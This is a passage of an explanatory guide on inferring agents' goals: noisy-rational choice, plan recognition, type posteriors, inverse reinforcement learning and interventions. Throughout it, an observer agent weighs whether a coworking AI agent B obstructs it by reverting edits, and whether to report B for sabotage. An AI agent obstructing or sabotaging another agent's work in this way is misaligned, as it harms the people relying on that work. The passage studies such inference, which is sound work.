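The observer could estimate 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 from past cases, but with a new agent it may have none. If it can say what each candidate agent wants, it can derive the likelihoods instead. The usual assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it tends to choose actions that serve its goal but sometimes chooses worse ones:

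P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value measures how well the action serves that goal, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1.

When the only options are to revert an edit or leave it, the difference in their values determines the probability of reverting. If an obstructive agent values reverting at 2.2 more than leaving the edit, and an agent with conflicting instructions values it at 0.4 more, the formula with β = 1 gives the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 used above. The script doesn't compare options, so its probability is 0.3 for any β.

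| β | Probability of a revert under obstruction | Probability of a revert under conflicting instructions | Posterior for obstruction after three reverts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The case against B is weak when the agent acts at random, because it then reverts equally often with either goal, and when the agent is perfectly reliable, because it then reverts every time with either goal. The observer also can't learn β from the reverts alone. β appears only multiplied by the values, so a careless agent with strong preferences can behave just like a careful agent with weak ones.

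### Comparing the costs of plans

Scoring one action at a time requires knowing how much each action contributes to a goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner instead score a whole series of actions by its cost to the agent. Their method needs a list of possible goals and a description of each available action, including its effects and cost, but no library of plans.

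Their earlier method kept a goal only if some cheapest plan for it contained the observed actions, so a single detour could rule out the true goal. The later one asks an ordinary planning program for two plans per goal. One is the cheapest plan for goal G that includes the observations O, with cost c(G, O). The other is the cheapest plan for G that doesn't include them, with cost c(G, not O). The difference Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O) gives the likelihood:

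P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ), and so P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The goal predicts the observed actions poorly when Δ is positive, meaning the actions were a detour on the way to the goal, and well when Δ is negative, meaning that avoiding them would have been the detour.

The main example is an agent walking across an 11 × 11 grid towards one of six goals, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. After six steps, the shortest route to A that includes those steps has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2, while the shortest route that doesn't has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1. The difference is about 3.2 for A but only about 0.8 for C. With β = 1 and equal priors, C is between seven and eight times as likely as A. The agent was heading for E by a roundabout path that didn't match a shortest route to any of the goals, so the earlier method would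 have rejected all six. The new method ranked E first after step 11.

Comparing the cost of complying with the cost of not complying can distinguish goals that a comparison with the lowest-cost plan overall would treat alike. In a second example, an agent that can't move diagonally starts by going up, and its goal may be directly above it, above and to the left, or above and to the right. A shortest route to each of the three can start by going up, so a comparison with the shortest route overall wouldn't separate them. But if the agent didn't start by going up, it would have to sidestep and come back to reach the goal directly above, while the other two goals have equally short routes that start sideways. The first move is therefore better evidence for the goal directly above.

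The formula considers only the best plan that contains the observations and the best plan that doesn't. If four plans for a goal have equal cost and only one contains the observations, an agent choosing evenly among them would produce those observations a quarter of the time, but the formula gives one half. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation that works when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones.

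They tested the method in six domains, including block stacking, parcel delivery and network intrusion, and showed it between 10% and 100% of the actions in a hidden plan. With an exact planner and at least half of the actions visible, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely. The exact planner took 20 to 35 minutes per problem on average in the block-stacking domain, which had 20 possible goals. A greedy planner took under a minute there, but with half of the actions visible it ranked the true goal among the most likely in only 54% of problems. These conditions were favourable because the list of possible goals always included the true one and the planner was given the cost of every action.

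In the codebase, this method could reverse what the reverts suggest. If reverting is the only way to restore the file to its release version, an agent with that goal must revert. An agent that wants to obstruct the observer has other options, such as deleting its branch, so it is less likely to revert. The earlier figures made reverts more likely under obstruction because they assumed that an agent with conflicting instructions is busy and misses edits. Whether another revert should raise or lower the observer's suspicion can therefore depend on what else B could have done and how diligent it is.

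B may also pursue several goals at once. *Empowering BDI Agents with Generalised Decision-Making* (Fraga Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2024) proposes extending this kind of recognition to belief-desire-intention agents, with each hypothesis covering a set of goals. The prior can reflect the agent's preferences, since an agent is more likely to commit to goals it values more. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and the likelihood it suggests separates hypotheses too weakly. It equals 1 / (1 + (1 − ε)), where ε runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the observations fit a plan for those goals. Even a complete mismatch gets a likelihood of one half, so no series of actions, however long, can more than double the odds between two hypotheses. With priors of 0.10 for obstruction and 0.60 for conflicting instructions, obstruction could never become the more probable explanation, whatever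 B did. The paper also lists problems that the proposal leaves open: the observer has to know the possible goals in advance, goals can change without notice, and the observer doesn't know how rational the other agent is.

### Whether people infer goals this way

Inverse planning means inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgements follow this method. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told it was an intelligent alien heading for one of the marked goals. The researchers compared the participants' ratings with those of several models, which all used the noisy-rational formula but allowed different goals.

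In the first model, the alien had one fixed goal. In the second, the goal could change with a small probability after any step, and in the third, the alien could visit one other place on the way to its goal. The researchers also tried a simple heuristic, which assumed that the goal was whatever the alien had most recently moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated three goals at various points along the alien's path, over 99 animations. The mazes had either a solid wall or a wall with a gap. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one to four complete paths to a goal and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and the participants' average ratings, checked on data held out from the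 fitting.

| Model | Goal at the current point | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most paths the latest move and the whole path point to the same goal. The two differed on paths where the alien went around a wall that had a gap in it. Goal B lay on the far side of the gap, so an alien heading there would have gone straight through. Participants took that unused route into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves fitted both equally well, while the heuristic's ratings for the two were about the same.

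When the list of goals is too narrow, purposeful actions can look like noise. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model could only treat an alien's change of direction as noise, so it fitted best with β = 0.5, while the changing-goal model fitted best with β = 2. An observer that finds B erratic should therefore consider that B may be pursuing a goal that isn't on the list.

No single model matched people's judgements best in every experiment. People allowed for changes of goal when judging a path as it unfolded, and for stops on the way when they had seen several paths through the same place. The experiments show that people's judgements resemble inverse planning when they know the possible goals and have been told that what they are watching is an agent, but not that those judgements are right about real agents. The cover story also ruled out the equivalent of the unaware script, and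 Baker and colleagues left for later work the question of how people decide whether something is an agent.

### When the agent's type can change

The calculation for the three reverts assumed that B was the same type throughout. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses what happens without that assumption, comparing three ways of combining observations. In the table, p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities, under a given type, of the actions observed at steps 1 to t. The observer computes a score for each type and divides it by the total, as before.

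| Posterior | Score | When it converges | When it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | prior × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ | Each agent keeps one type, and every listed type has a prior above zero | An agent switches type |
| Sum | prior × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ) | The types come to choose different actions and stop choosing at random | Types behave alike or randomly, or one agent's type depends on another's |
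| Correlated | prior of a combination of types × the sum, over all steps, of the agents' probabilities multiplied together | As for the sum, and agents' types may depend on one another | Types behave alike or randomly |

All three results require the true types to be on the list. Even then, the product posterior guarantees only that the observer's predictions become correct, and the observer may never identify the type. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types that cooperate as long as the observer does. If the observer defects, one type has a 10% chance of defecting forever and the other a 50% chance. Once the agent starts defecting permanently, the observer can predict all its later actions but can't be certain which type it is.

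The product posterior can become undefined if the agent switches type. For example, an agent might become one of two types at random in each round, where one type always plays A and the other always plays B. Once both actions have appeared, each type has assigned probability 0 to an observed action, so every product is 0 and the products can't be normalized.

Adding the probabilities solves this problem, because one failed prediction no longer eliminates a type. In that example, the sum posterior correctly settles on one half for each type. But it gives the wrong answer when the types' predictions overlap. Suppose the agent always plays A, and the candidates are a type that always plays A and a type that plays A or B at random. The product posterior converges on the first type. Under the sum posterior, the first type gains 1 in each round and the second gains ½, so with equal priors the probabilities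 stay at two thirds and one third.

The sum formula has another weakness, which is missing from the theorem about it. Each type's score is its prior multiplied by a sum that grows at a steady rate, so the prior still affects the result no matter how many actions are observed. The result can match the true mix of types only if the priors are equal, as they are in all the paper's examples. The correlated formula has the same limitation.

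The correlated posterior is for agents whose types depend on one another. For example, two agents might each play A or B, but never the same action in the same round. If each plays A half the time, the sum posterior, which scores the agents separately, assigns probability one quarter to each of the four combinations. The correlated posterior scores the combinations directly, so its probabilities for the two that never occur fall toward zero. But the number of combinations it has to score grows exponentially with the number of agents.

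Neither the product nor the sum works if B's type switches in the codebase. Suppose the script and a person who wants to obstruct the observer both act through B's account, and a coin toss decides which of them is active for each edit. Together they revert 60% of edits, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. That is exactly the rate for conflicting instructions, so the product posterior converges on that explanation, which is never true. The observer will predict the reverts correctly but be wrong about why they happen. The sum posterior ends up at about 0.11, 0.61 and 0.27, close to where it started, and it would be the same after a hundred reverts in a row as after one.

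The observer can instead define a type whose behavior changes. A type's actions can depend on the whole history, so "follows its instructions until the release and obstructs afterwards" can be a single entry on the list, and the product posterior handles it like any other. The changing-goal model in the maze experiments gave the alien a fixed chance of switching goals after each step, so old evidence gradually lost weight. Both approaches require the observer to anticipate the change.

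### How the prior affects long-run payoff

In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019) tested whether the prior stops mattering once the observer has seen enough actions. They used 78 repeated games, each with two players who each choose between two actions. The players prefer the same outcome in 21 of the games and different outcomes in the other 57. An artificial player used the product posterior to predict its opponent and planned a few moves ahead. It considered ten candidate types, always including the true one.

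The researchers ran each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent. One was a randomly generated type, which played for 100 rounds. The other two modelled the player from its past actions and played for 10,000 rounds. The researchers repeated all of this with ten priors and three ways of generating types: rule-followers that seek a particular outcome, decision trees and small neural networks.

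One prior gave every type the same probability, and another put nearly all the probability on a random half of the types. The other eight were based on payoffs. For instance, the "utility" prior favoured the types against which the player could earn most, and the "Stackelberg" prior favoured types that would do well when the player responded as best it could.

The player often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20, but the prior could still significantly affect the player's payoffs long afterwards. The prior influenced the player's first few actions, and the opponent's responses to those could change the course of the game. For example, a generated "trigger" agent follows a particular sequence of joint actions until the other player departs from it once, then plays defensively for the rest of the game. By the time the player recognises such an agent, it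 may be too late to cooperate.

Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because the player could see that its opening had been poor and recover. At other times it increased the effect, because a player that looks only one or two moves ahead may not notice any difference between two types and so opens the same way under either prior. Planning deep enough to be safe takes a lot of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of moves.

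Albrecht and colleagues found that the payoff-based priors had consistent effects. The utility prior tended to raise the player's own payoff, while the Stackelberg prior tended to raise the opponent's payoff, total welfare and fairness. The random prior did not consistently do better or worse than the equal one, so the benefit didn't come from concentrating on fewer types. The prior had no influence on the opponent's type, so none of these priors was a better guess about it. The researchers suggest that the benefit came from optimism. The player started out as if it faced the kind of opponent its prior favoured, did well if it was right, and quickly corrected itself if it was wrong.

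Quick correction depended on the true type being on the list, and the games had only two actions. The result still matters for the observer in the codebase. An observer that starts out suspicious may lock the configuration file after the first revert, and B's operator may respond by tightening B's instructions, which produces more reverts. If the observer asks about the file first, it may never see a second revert. But a prior chosen because it leads to good opening moves is not an estimate of what B is, so if the observer later has to decide whether to report B for sabotage, it should calculate from its actual prior of 0.10.

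## What to do when actions are ambiguous or no candidate fits

Scoring explanations against B's reverts works if the explanations predict different actions and one of them is true. If two explanations predict the same actions, further reverts don't shift their relative probabilities from the prior. If the true explanation is missing, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the others, and one of them can end up with just as high a probability as if it were true. More varied evidence can help with ambiguity, but a missing explanation has to be added to the list.

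### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) pointed out that many reward functions usually fit the behaviour, even if the observer knows the agent's whole policy and that it is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward function that is zero everywhere always fits, because an agent that gains nothing from any action can't choose badly. Any number of reverts by B is therefore consistent with B not caring about anything.

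Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero function, but it is a convention for picking one answer and doesn't make that answer more likely to be true. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that real demonstrations are noisy and that the observer's list of features always misses something the agent cared about, so the observed behaviour may not clearly outperform the alternatives under any candidate function.

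Assuming that the agent is noisily rational doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number Φ attached to each state of the world. Take any reward r and a discount factor γ, which says how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. The following reward produces exactly the same behaviour:

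r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole run, with later rewards discounted, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which no action can change. Suppose B gets a point for each hour that the configuration file matches the release. If the matching state has a potential of 5 and the changed state a potential of 0, then with γ close to 1, the new function gives B about 5 extra points whenever it undoes an edit and subtracts 5 whenever someone makes one. Agents with the old and new rewards act identically, though someone comparing the rewards would say that the first agent protects the release and the second enjoys undoing other people's work. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the reward in situations the agent never reaches.

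### Separating goals from mistakes

So far the observer has known how B turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and errors. The observer knows the policy π and wants to find R and p, given only that p(R) = π.

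Any reward function fits the policy π, because some planner produces π whatever the reward is. The table gives five ways to describe B if its policy is to keep restoring the configuration file.

| Planner | Reward | Description of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows B's policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what it does |
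| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 otherwise | Always does what it least wants |
| Plans sensibly, with some lapses | Points for a file that matches the release | Protects the release |
| As in the previous row, but reverses the sign of the reward before planning | Points lost for a file that matches the release | Wants the file changed and gets everything backwards |

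Preferring simpler pairs does not single out the fourth row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The first three rows need only the policy and a little extra code, so they are among the simplest fitting pairs. Reversing both signs also takes little code, so the fifth row is about as simple as the fourth.

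Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the first three, because it has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how large they are. Judgements about this vary between cultures, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple procedure that reproduces these judgements.

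This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable account of a human being is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might use goals and a fallible planner. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity wouldn't distinguish an agent that protects the release from one that wants the file changed but always chooses the actions that least serve that goal.

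Watching B in more environments can settle the ambiguity between rewards if B is known to be optimal, but it doesn't help in general, because a planner that ignores its reward can fit any behaviour in any number of environments. This could be serious if the observer wants to act on B's behalf. With no assumptions about B's rationality, whatever the observer does, some reward function that fits B's behaviour makes the observer's loss at least half of the worst possible.

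Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it can't learn from behaviour. They hope that a few minimal ones will be enough. In the noisy-rational formula, for example, an agent with β = 1 that values reverting an edit 2.2 more than leaving it reverts 90% of the time. So does an agent with β = −1 that values reverting 2.2 less. The small assumption that β is positive, meaning that B is more likely to do what it prefers, rules out the second agent.

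The observer can be wrong about some other things. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the noisy-rational model tolerates many kinds of error about how the agent really chooses, while a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that the noisy-rational model tolerates any error in β. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how actions affect the world, a wide class of models, including this one, can no longer guarantee a reward close to the true one. The potentials above help explain this, since terms that cancel under one discount factor don't cancel under another.

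Assuming a particular bias can help more than assuming none. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chan and colleagues in which modelling people's systematic irrationality improved the inferred rewards. If the reward is already known, the observer can infer the biases instead. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reliably recovered 215 different combinations of attentional biases in simulated agents, using 80 trajectories for each. The paper leaves the harder problem of inferring rewards and biases together for later work.

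### How far behaviour narrows the possibilities

An observer can keep every reward function that fits the evidence instead of looking for one answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these functions the feasible set. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and proceed as if it were true. They propose choosing the answer whose largest error across the set is smallest, and reporting that error.

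Suppose the observer knows that B reverts 90% of edits and wants to know how strongly B prefers reverting. If β is between 0.5 and 2, the difference in value is between 1.1 and 4.4. An observer that picks 1.1 could be wrong by as much as 3.3, but one that picks the midpoint, 2.75, is wrong by at most 1.65. If an error of 1.65 is too large for the purpose, the observer needs more evidence.

New evidence can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that the set also shrinks steadily when the evidence comes from several demonstrators, none of whom behaves optimally. In the codebase, the observer could look at other agents that work for the same operator, if it has reason to think they share B's goal.

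The observer may not need the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for any reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one. Even such a reward can be impossible to identify if all the data come from one fixed pair of policies, for instance if the observer always makes the same edit and B always responds the same way.

Knowing B's goal wouldn't settle what it will do next, because agents also act on beliefs about how the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants the best outcome for patients. It has learned exactly how both treatments work in the patients it knows. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a set level. Two models of the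 disease fit all the data so far. This is how often each treatment gives a good outcome according to them:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar patients, either model | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Patients on the second drug, one model | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Patients on the second drug, the other model | 4/5 | 2/5 |

An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so it can't predict which treatment the AI will choose for the new patients. But it can work out that the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when such limits rule out a decision. Roughly, they are more likely to do so if the new situation was already common in the data.

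### Changing the incentives

Waiting for a revealing situation can take a long time, so the observer may want to create one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops all the water, but it doesn't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters reverse the two probabilities for the cheese, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left.

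The experimenters can also find out whether the mouse cares about being on the right or only about cheese. They make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, then change how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The observer can do something similar with B. It can move its own settings to another file, so that reverting the configuration file no longer affects its work. Or it can ask the release manager to include its edit in the new release version.

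| Change, once B knows about it | Obstruct the observer | Keep the file at its release version | Restore the folder from a stored copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observer's work no longer depends on the file | Stops reverting | Keeps reverting | Keeps reverting |
| Observer's edit becomes the release version | Keeps reverting | Stops reverting | Keeps reverting |

The two changes together distinguish all three explanations, whereas ordinary reverts would leave some doubt no matter how many the observer saw. But the test only works if B knows about the changes. If the observer moves its settings without B knowing, an obstructive B will keep reverting the old file, and the observer will wrongly conclude that B isn't obstructive. B must also care enough about the goal to adjust, and must not be changing its behaviour to mislead the observer.

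Some systems were designed or trained for a goal but don't adapt when circumstances change. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat behaves as before, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. They say the same of most trained policies, which would change only with retraining. If B doesn't respond to a changed incentive, its policy may be fixed, but the people or training process that produced it may still have had a goal.

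These experiments don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because a policy could include "stop reverting when the observer moves its settings" as a bare rule, with no goal behind it. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents and goals, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which is itself an assumption about rationality. Even without that assumption, the observer learns how B behaves in situations the observer would not otherwise have seen.

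Some differences between users remain hidden even from an observer that intervenes. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. Suppose a biased user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Two options that actually succeed 60% and 20% of the time will seem to succeed 80% and 60% of the time. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, and whose options actually succeed 80% and 60% of the time, is exactly as likely to make any given sequence of picks, so no record of picks, however long, can distinguish the two users.

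An observer can expose confirmation bias more easily, by making one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a biased user who was already confident in it explains the failures away and stays with it. If the user starts out confident enough, the observer can identify the bias with as little error as desired after a finite number of forced failures. The same test can't distinguish an unbiased user from one who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because both interpret forced failures the same way. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening is an open question.

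### When the true explanation is missing

If the observer had never thought of conflicting instructions, obstruction and the script would keep their relative odds, so their priors would rise from 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.25 and 0.75.

| | Obstruction | Unaware script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability of three reverts | 0.729 | 0.027 |
| Prior × probability of three reverts | 0.182 | 0.020 |
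| Posterior | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With the full list, the probability of obstruction after the same three reverts was 0.35. It is higher with the shorter list only because the best innocent explanation is missing; the observer has no new evidence against B.

More data of the same kind won't correct this. Suppose B has conflicting instructions and reverts 60% of edits. The observer then moves from one wrong explanation to another. After six reverts in ten edits, the probability of obstruction has fallen to 0.09 and that of the script has risen to 0.91. After 60 reverts in 100 edits, the observer is more than 99.999% sure that B is a script.

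The observer might instead look at what else B is doing. Suppose it finds that B is building its own version of the program on a separate branch, with daily commits that rely on the release settings. An obstructive agent would have little reason to do this, so the observer gives these commits a probability of 0.01 under obstruction. A script that only copies files could hardly make them, so the observer gives them a probability of 0.001 under that explanation. Starting from the posterior after three reverts, Bayes' rule now raises the probability of obstruction to 0.99. If the list had included conflicting instructions, and the observer had given the commits a probability of 0.5 under that explanation, the probability of conflicting instructions would have risen to 0.99 instead.

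The warning sign is a low P(e), the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the overall probability the observer had given to what it has just seen. With the short list, the observer had given B building its own version a probability of only 0.009. Dividing by P(e) makes the posterior add up to 1, which hides how poorly every explanation predicted the action. The posterior can therefore rank the explanations but not show whether any of them is good enough.

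Any particular long record is improbable, so a low P(e) doesn't prove that something is missing. Even if B reverts each edit at random with probability one half, each possible record of a hundred edits has a probability of about one in 10^30. The observer needs to compare the record's probability with the probabilities of records that the explanation would normally produce. In the hundred edits above, the script should have reverted about 30, give or take 5, and an obstructive agent about 90, give or take 3. A count of 60 is far outside both ranges.

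### Testing an explanation on its own

Counting works here because each explanation predicts the same revert rate for every edit. When the predictions change with the history, the observer needs something more general. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test that takes one hypothesis about an agent and decides whether to reject it, without comparing it with any other. It works as follows:

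1. After each action, the observer notes what probability the hypothesis had given to every available action.
2. It draws an imaginary action from those probabilities. Over time this builds up an imaginary record to set beside the real one.
3. It scores both records with one or more score functions and takes the difference. It averages these differences over all the steps so far to get the test statistic.
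4. It draws many more imaginary records in the same way (50 in most of the experiments) and calculates the statistic for each of them in place of the real record. It then fits a curve to the results, which shows how much the statistic varies when the hypothesis is true.
5. It divides the height of the curve at the real statistic by the height of the curve's peak, and rejects the hypothesis if the result is below 0.01.

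The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. The statistic's distribution is often lopsided early on and approaches an ordinary bell curve later. The ratio in the last step is used in place of a p-value, which would normally be an area under the tail of the curve. On an ordinary bell curve, the ratio falls below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the peak, beyond which the tails hold about 0.24% of the area. The rule therefore requires stronger evidence to reject a hypothesis than a standard 1% test does.

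Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three score functions. The first divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the most likely action and averages the results. The second measures how close the probability of the action taken is to the probabilities of the actions the hypothesis would typically produce. The third compares how often the agent took each action with how often the hypothesis predicted it overall.

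Under the script hypothesis, for example, leaving an edit is the most likely action, so with the first function, leaving an edit scores 1 and reverting one scores 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The table shows the average scores over the hundred edits.

| Hypothesis | Expected score if it is true | Actual score with 60 reverts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obstruction | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Unaware script | 0.83 | 0.66 |

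Both explanations score much worse than they should, although the posterior had almost no doubt about the script.

In the first set of experiments, the simulated agents chose from 2, 10 or 20 actions with random probabilities that changed at every step. The researchers ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, half with a true hypothesis and half with a false one. The test's accuracy was often close to 100%. The main exception was the third score function used alone, which rarely detected false hypotheses. All of these random agents take each action about equally often in the long run, so overall frequencies don't distinguish them. Adding the first function solved the problem. Average accuracy was still 90% when the test drew only 10 imaginary records instead of 50.

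The test did less well with agents that adapt to the other player. It usually accepted true hypotheses, but its accuracy on false ones was mixed, whichever score functions it used, because the observer didn't try to provoke informative behaviour. Some agents were decision trees that branched on the observer's past actions. If the observer never took the actions that led to a branch, a hypothesis that was wrong only about that branch always passed. When the observer acted at random, accuracy improved significantly, especially for the decision trees. It stayed relatively low for agents controlled by small neural networks, partly because two different networks can choose actions with almost the same probabilities.

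An observer that rejects every candidate on its list can fall back on a cautious default or look for a new explanation. Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, study players who regularly test their current hypothesis about an opponent against the opponent's recent actions and adopt a new one when it fails. Albrecht and colleagues show, however, that an observer with the wrong types can still complete its task optimally if the interaction it imagines matches the real one step by step, in the precise sense known as probabilistic bisimulation.

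### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows when an observer can expect its predictions to become accurate without such tests. It considers players in an infinitely repeated game who update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. A player's predictions of future play become accurate if the player gives positive probability to every event that really has positive probability, a condition called absolute continuity. A simple way to meet this condition is to put some positive probability on the strategy the opponent actually uses, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth.

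Even a small prior on the true explanation is enough for the observer's predictions to become accurate eventually. If that prior is w, the overall probability the observer assigns to any record is at least w times the record's true probability. If its predictions stayed bad forever, the probability it assigns would eventually fall below that minimum, which is impossible. In the codebase, if B reverts 60% of the edits, a prior of 0.001 for conflicting instructions would let that explanation overtake the script explanation after about 35 edits.

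The condition is hard to guarantee when the other agent is also learning. B's strategy may then depend on what B believes about the observer, and the observer can't easily list every such strategy. Albrecht and colleagues cite results by Nachbar and by Foster and Young showing that, in certain games, players who maintain beliefs like these cannot both predict correctly and respond optimally to their predictions.

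Even when the condition holds, it only makes the observer right about what actually happens, and the observer may stay wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe equilibria in which all players respond as well as they can to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that occurs in play. Players can still hold false beliefs about situations that never arise, because they see nothing that contradicts them.

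The observer could easily end up in this position. Suppose an edit to the configuration file takes an hour and saves five hours if it survives. If the observer thinks B would revert it with probability 0.9, it expects to lose half an hour by making the edit, so it leaves the file alone and B has nothing to revert. The log then looks the same whether B is still waiting to obstruct the observer or the release has gone out and B no longer cares about the file. The hypothesis test from the previous section can't distinguish "B reverts every edit" from "B reverts nothing", because both predict the same record when nobody makes an edit.

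The observer can correct this false belief by making one edit that seems unwise given its current beliefs, which would lose it at most an hour. Other false beliefs are harder to test. To find out whether B would retaliate against a complaint, the observer would have to make an edit, have B revert it, and then complain. An observer that has stopped editing the file never has a revert to complain about, so it could go on believing that B would retaliate for as long as the two agents share the codebase.

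## How to model an agent that is modelling you

So far the observer has treated B's habits as facts to discover. But if B is also predicting the observer, B may change those habits in response to what the observer does. Suppose B checks one file each hour and reverts any edit it finds there. The observer sees in the log that B checks the configuration file in the mornings and the test file in the afternoons, so it starts editing the configuration file in the afternoons. B can read the log too, and within a few days it starts checking the configuration file in the afternoons, so the observer's prediction is now wrong because the observer acted on it.

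Sometimes no combination of intentions is stable. *Intentions in Equilibrium* (Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2010) gives an example in which Alice wants to go to the pub unless Bob will be there, and Bob wants to go only if Alice will. If Alice intends to go, Bob does too, so Alice decides to stay at home. Then Bob stays at home as well, and Alice wants to go again.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as an infinite regress, because each agent's prediction has to account for the other's prediction of it. Some learning algorithms estimate how an agent's actions will change what other agents learn, but they often assume that the others aren't doing the same.

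### Levels of reasoning

The simplest way to stop the regress is to cut it off at a fixed depth. A depth-0 agent doesn't consider how the other agent reasons. A depth-1 agent assumes the other has depth 0 and responds to what such an agent would do. A depth-2 agent assumes the other has depth 1, and so on.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of depth with a game. Two agents each choose A or B without communicating. They get 5 points each if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both have just chosen A, and each remembers only the other's last choice.

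| Depth | Expects the partner to choose | Reason | Chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A | The partner chose A last time | B |
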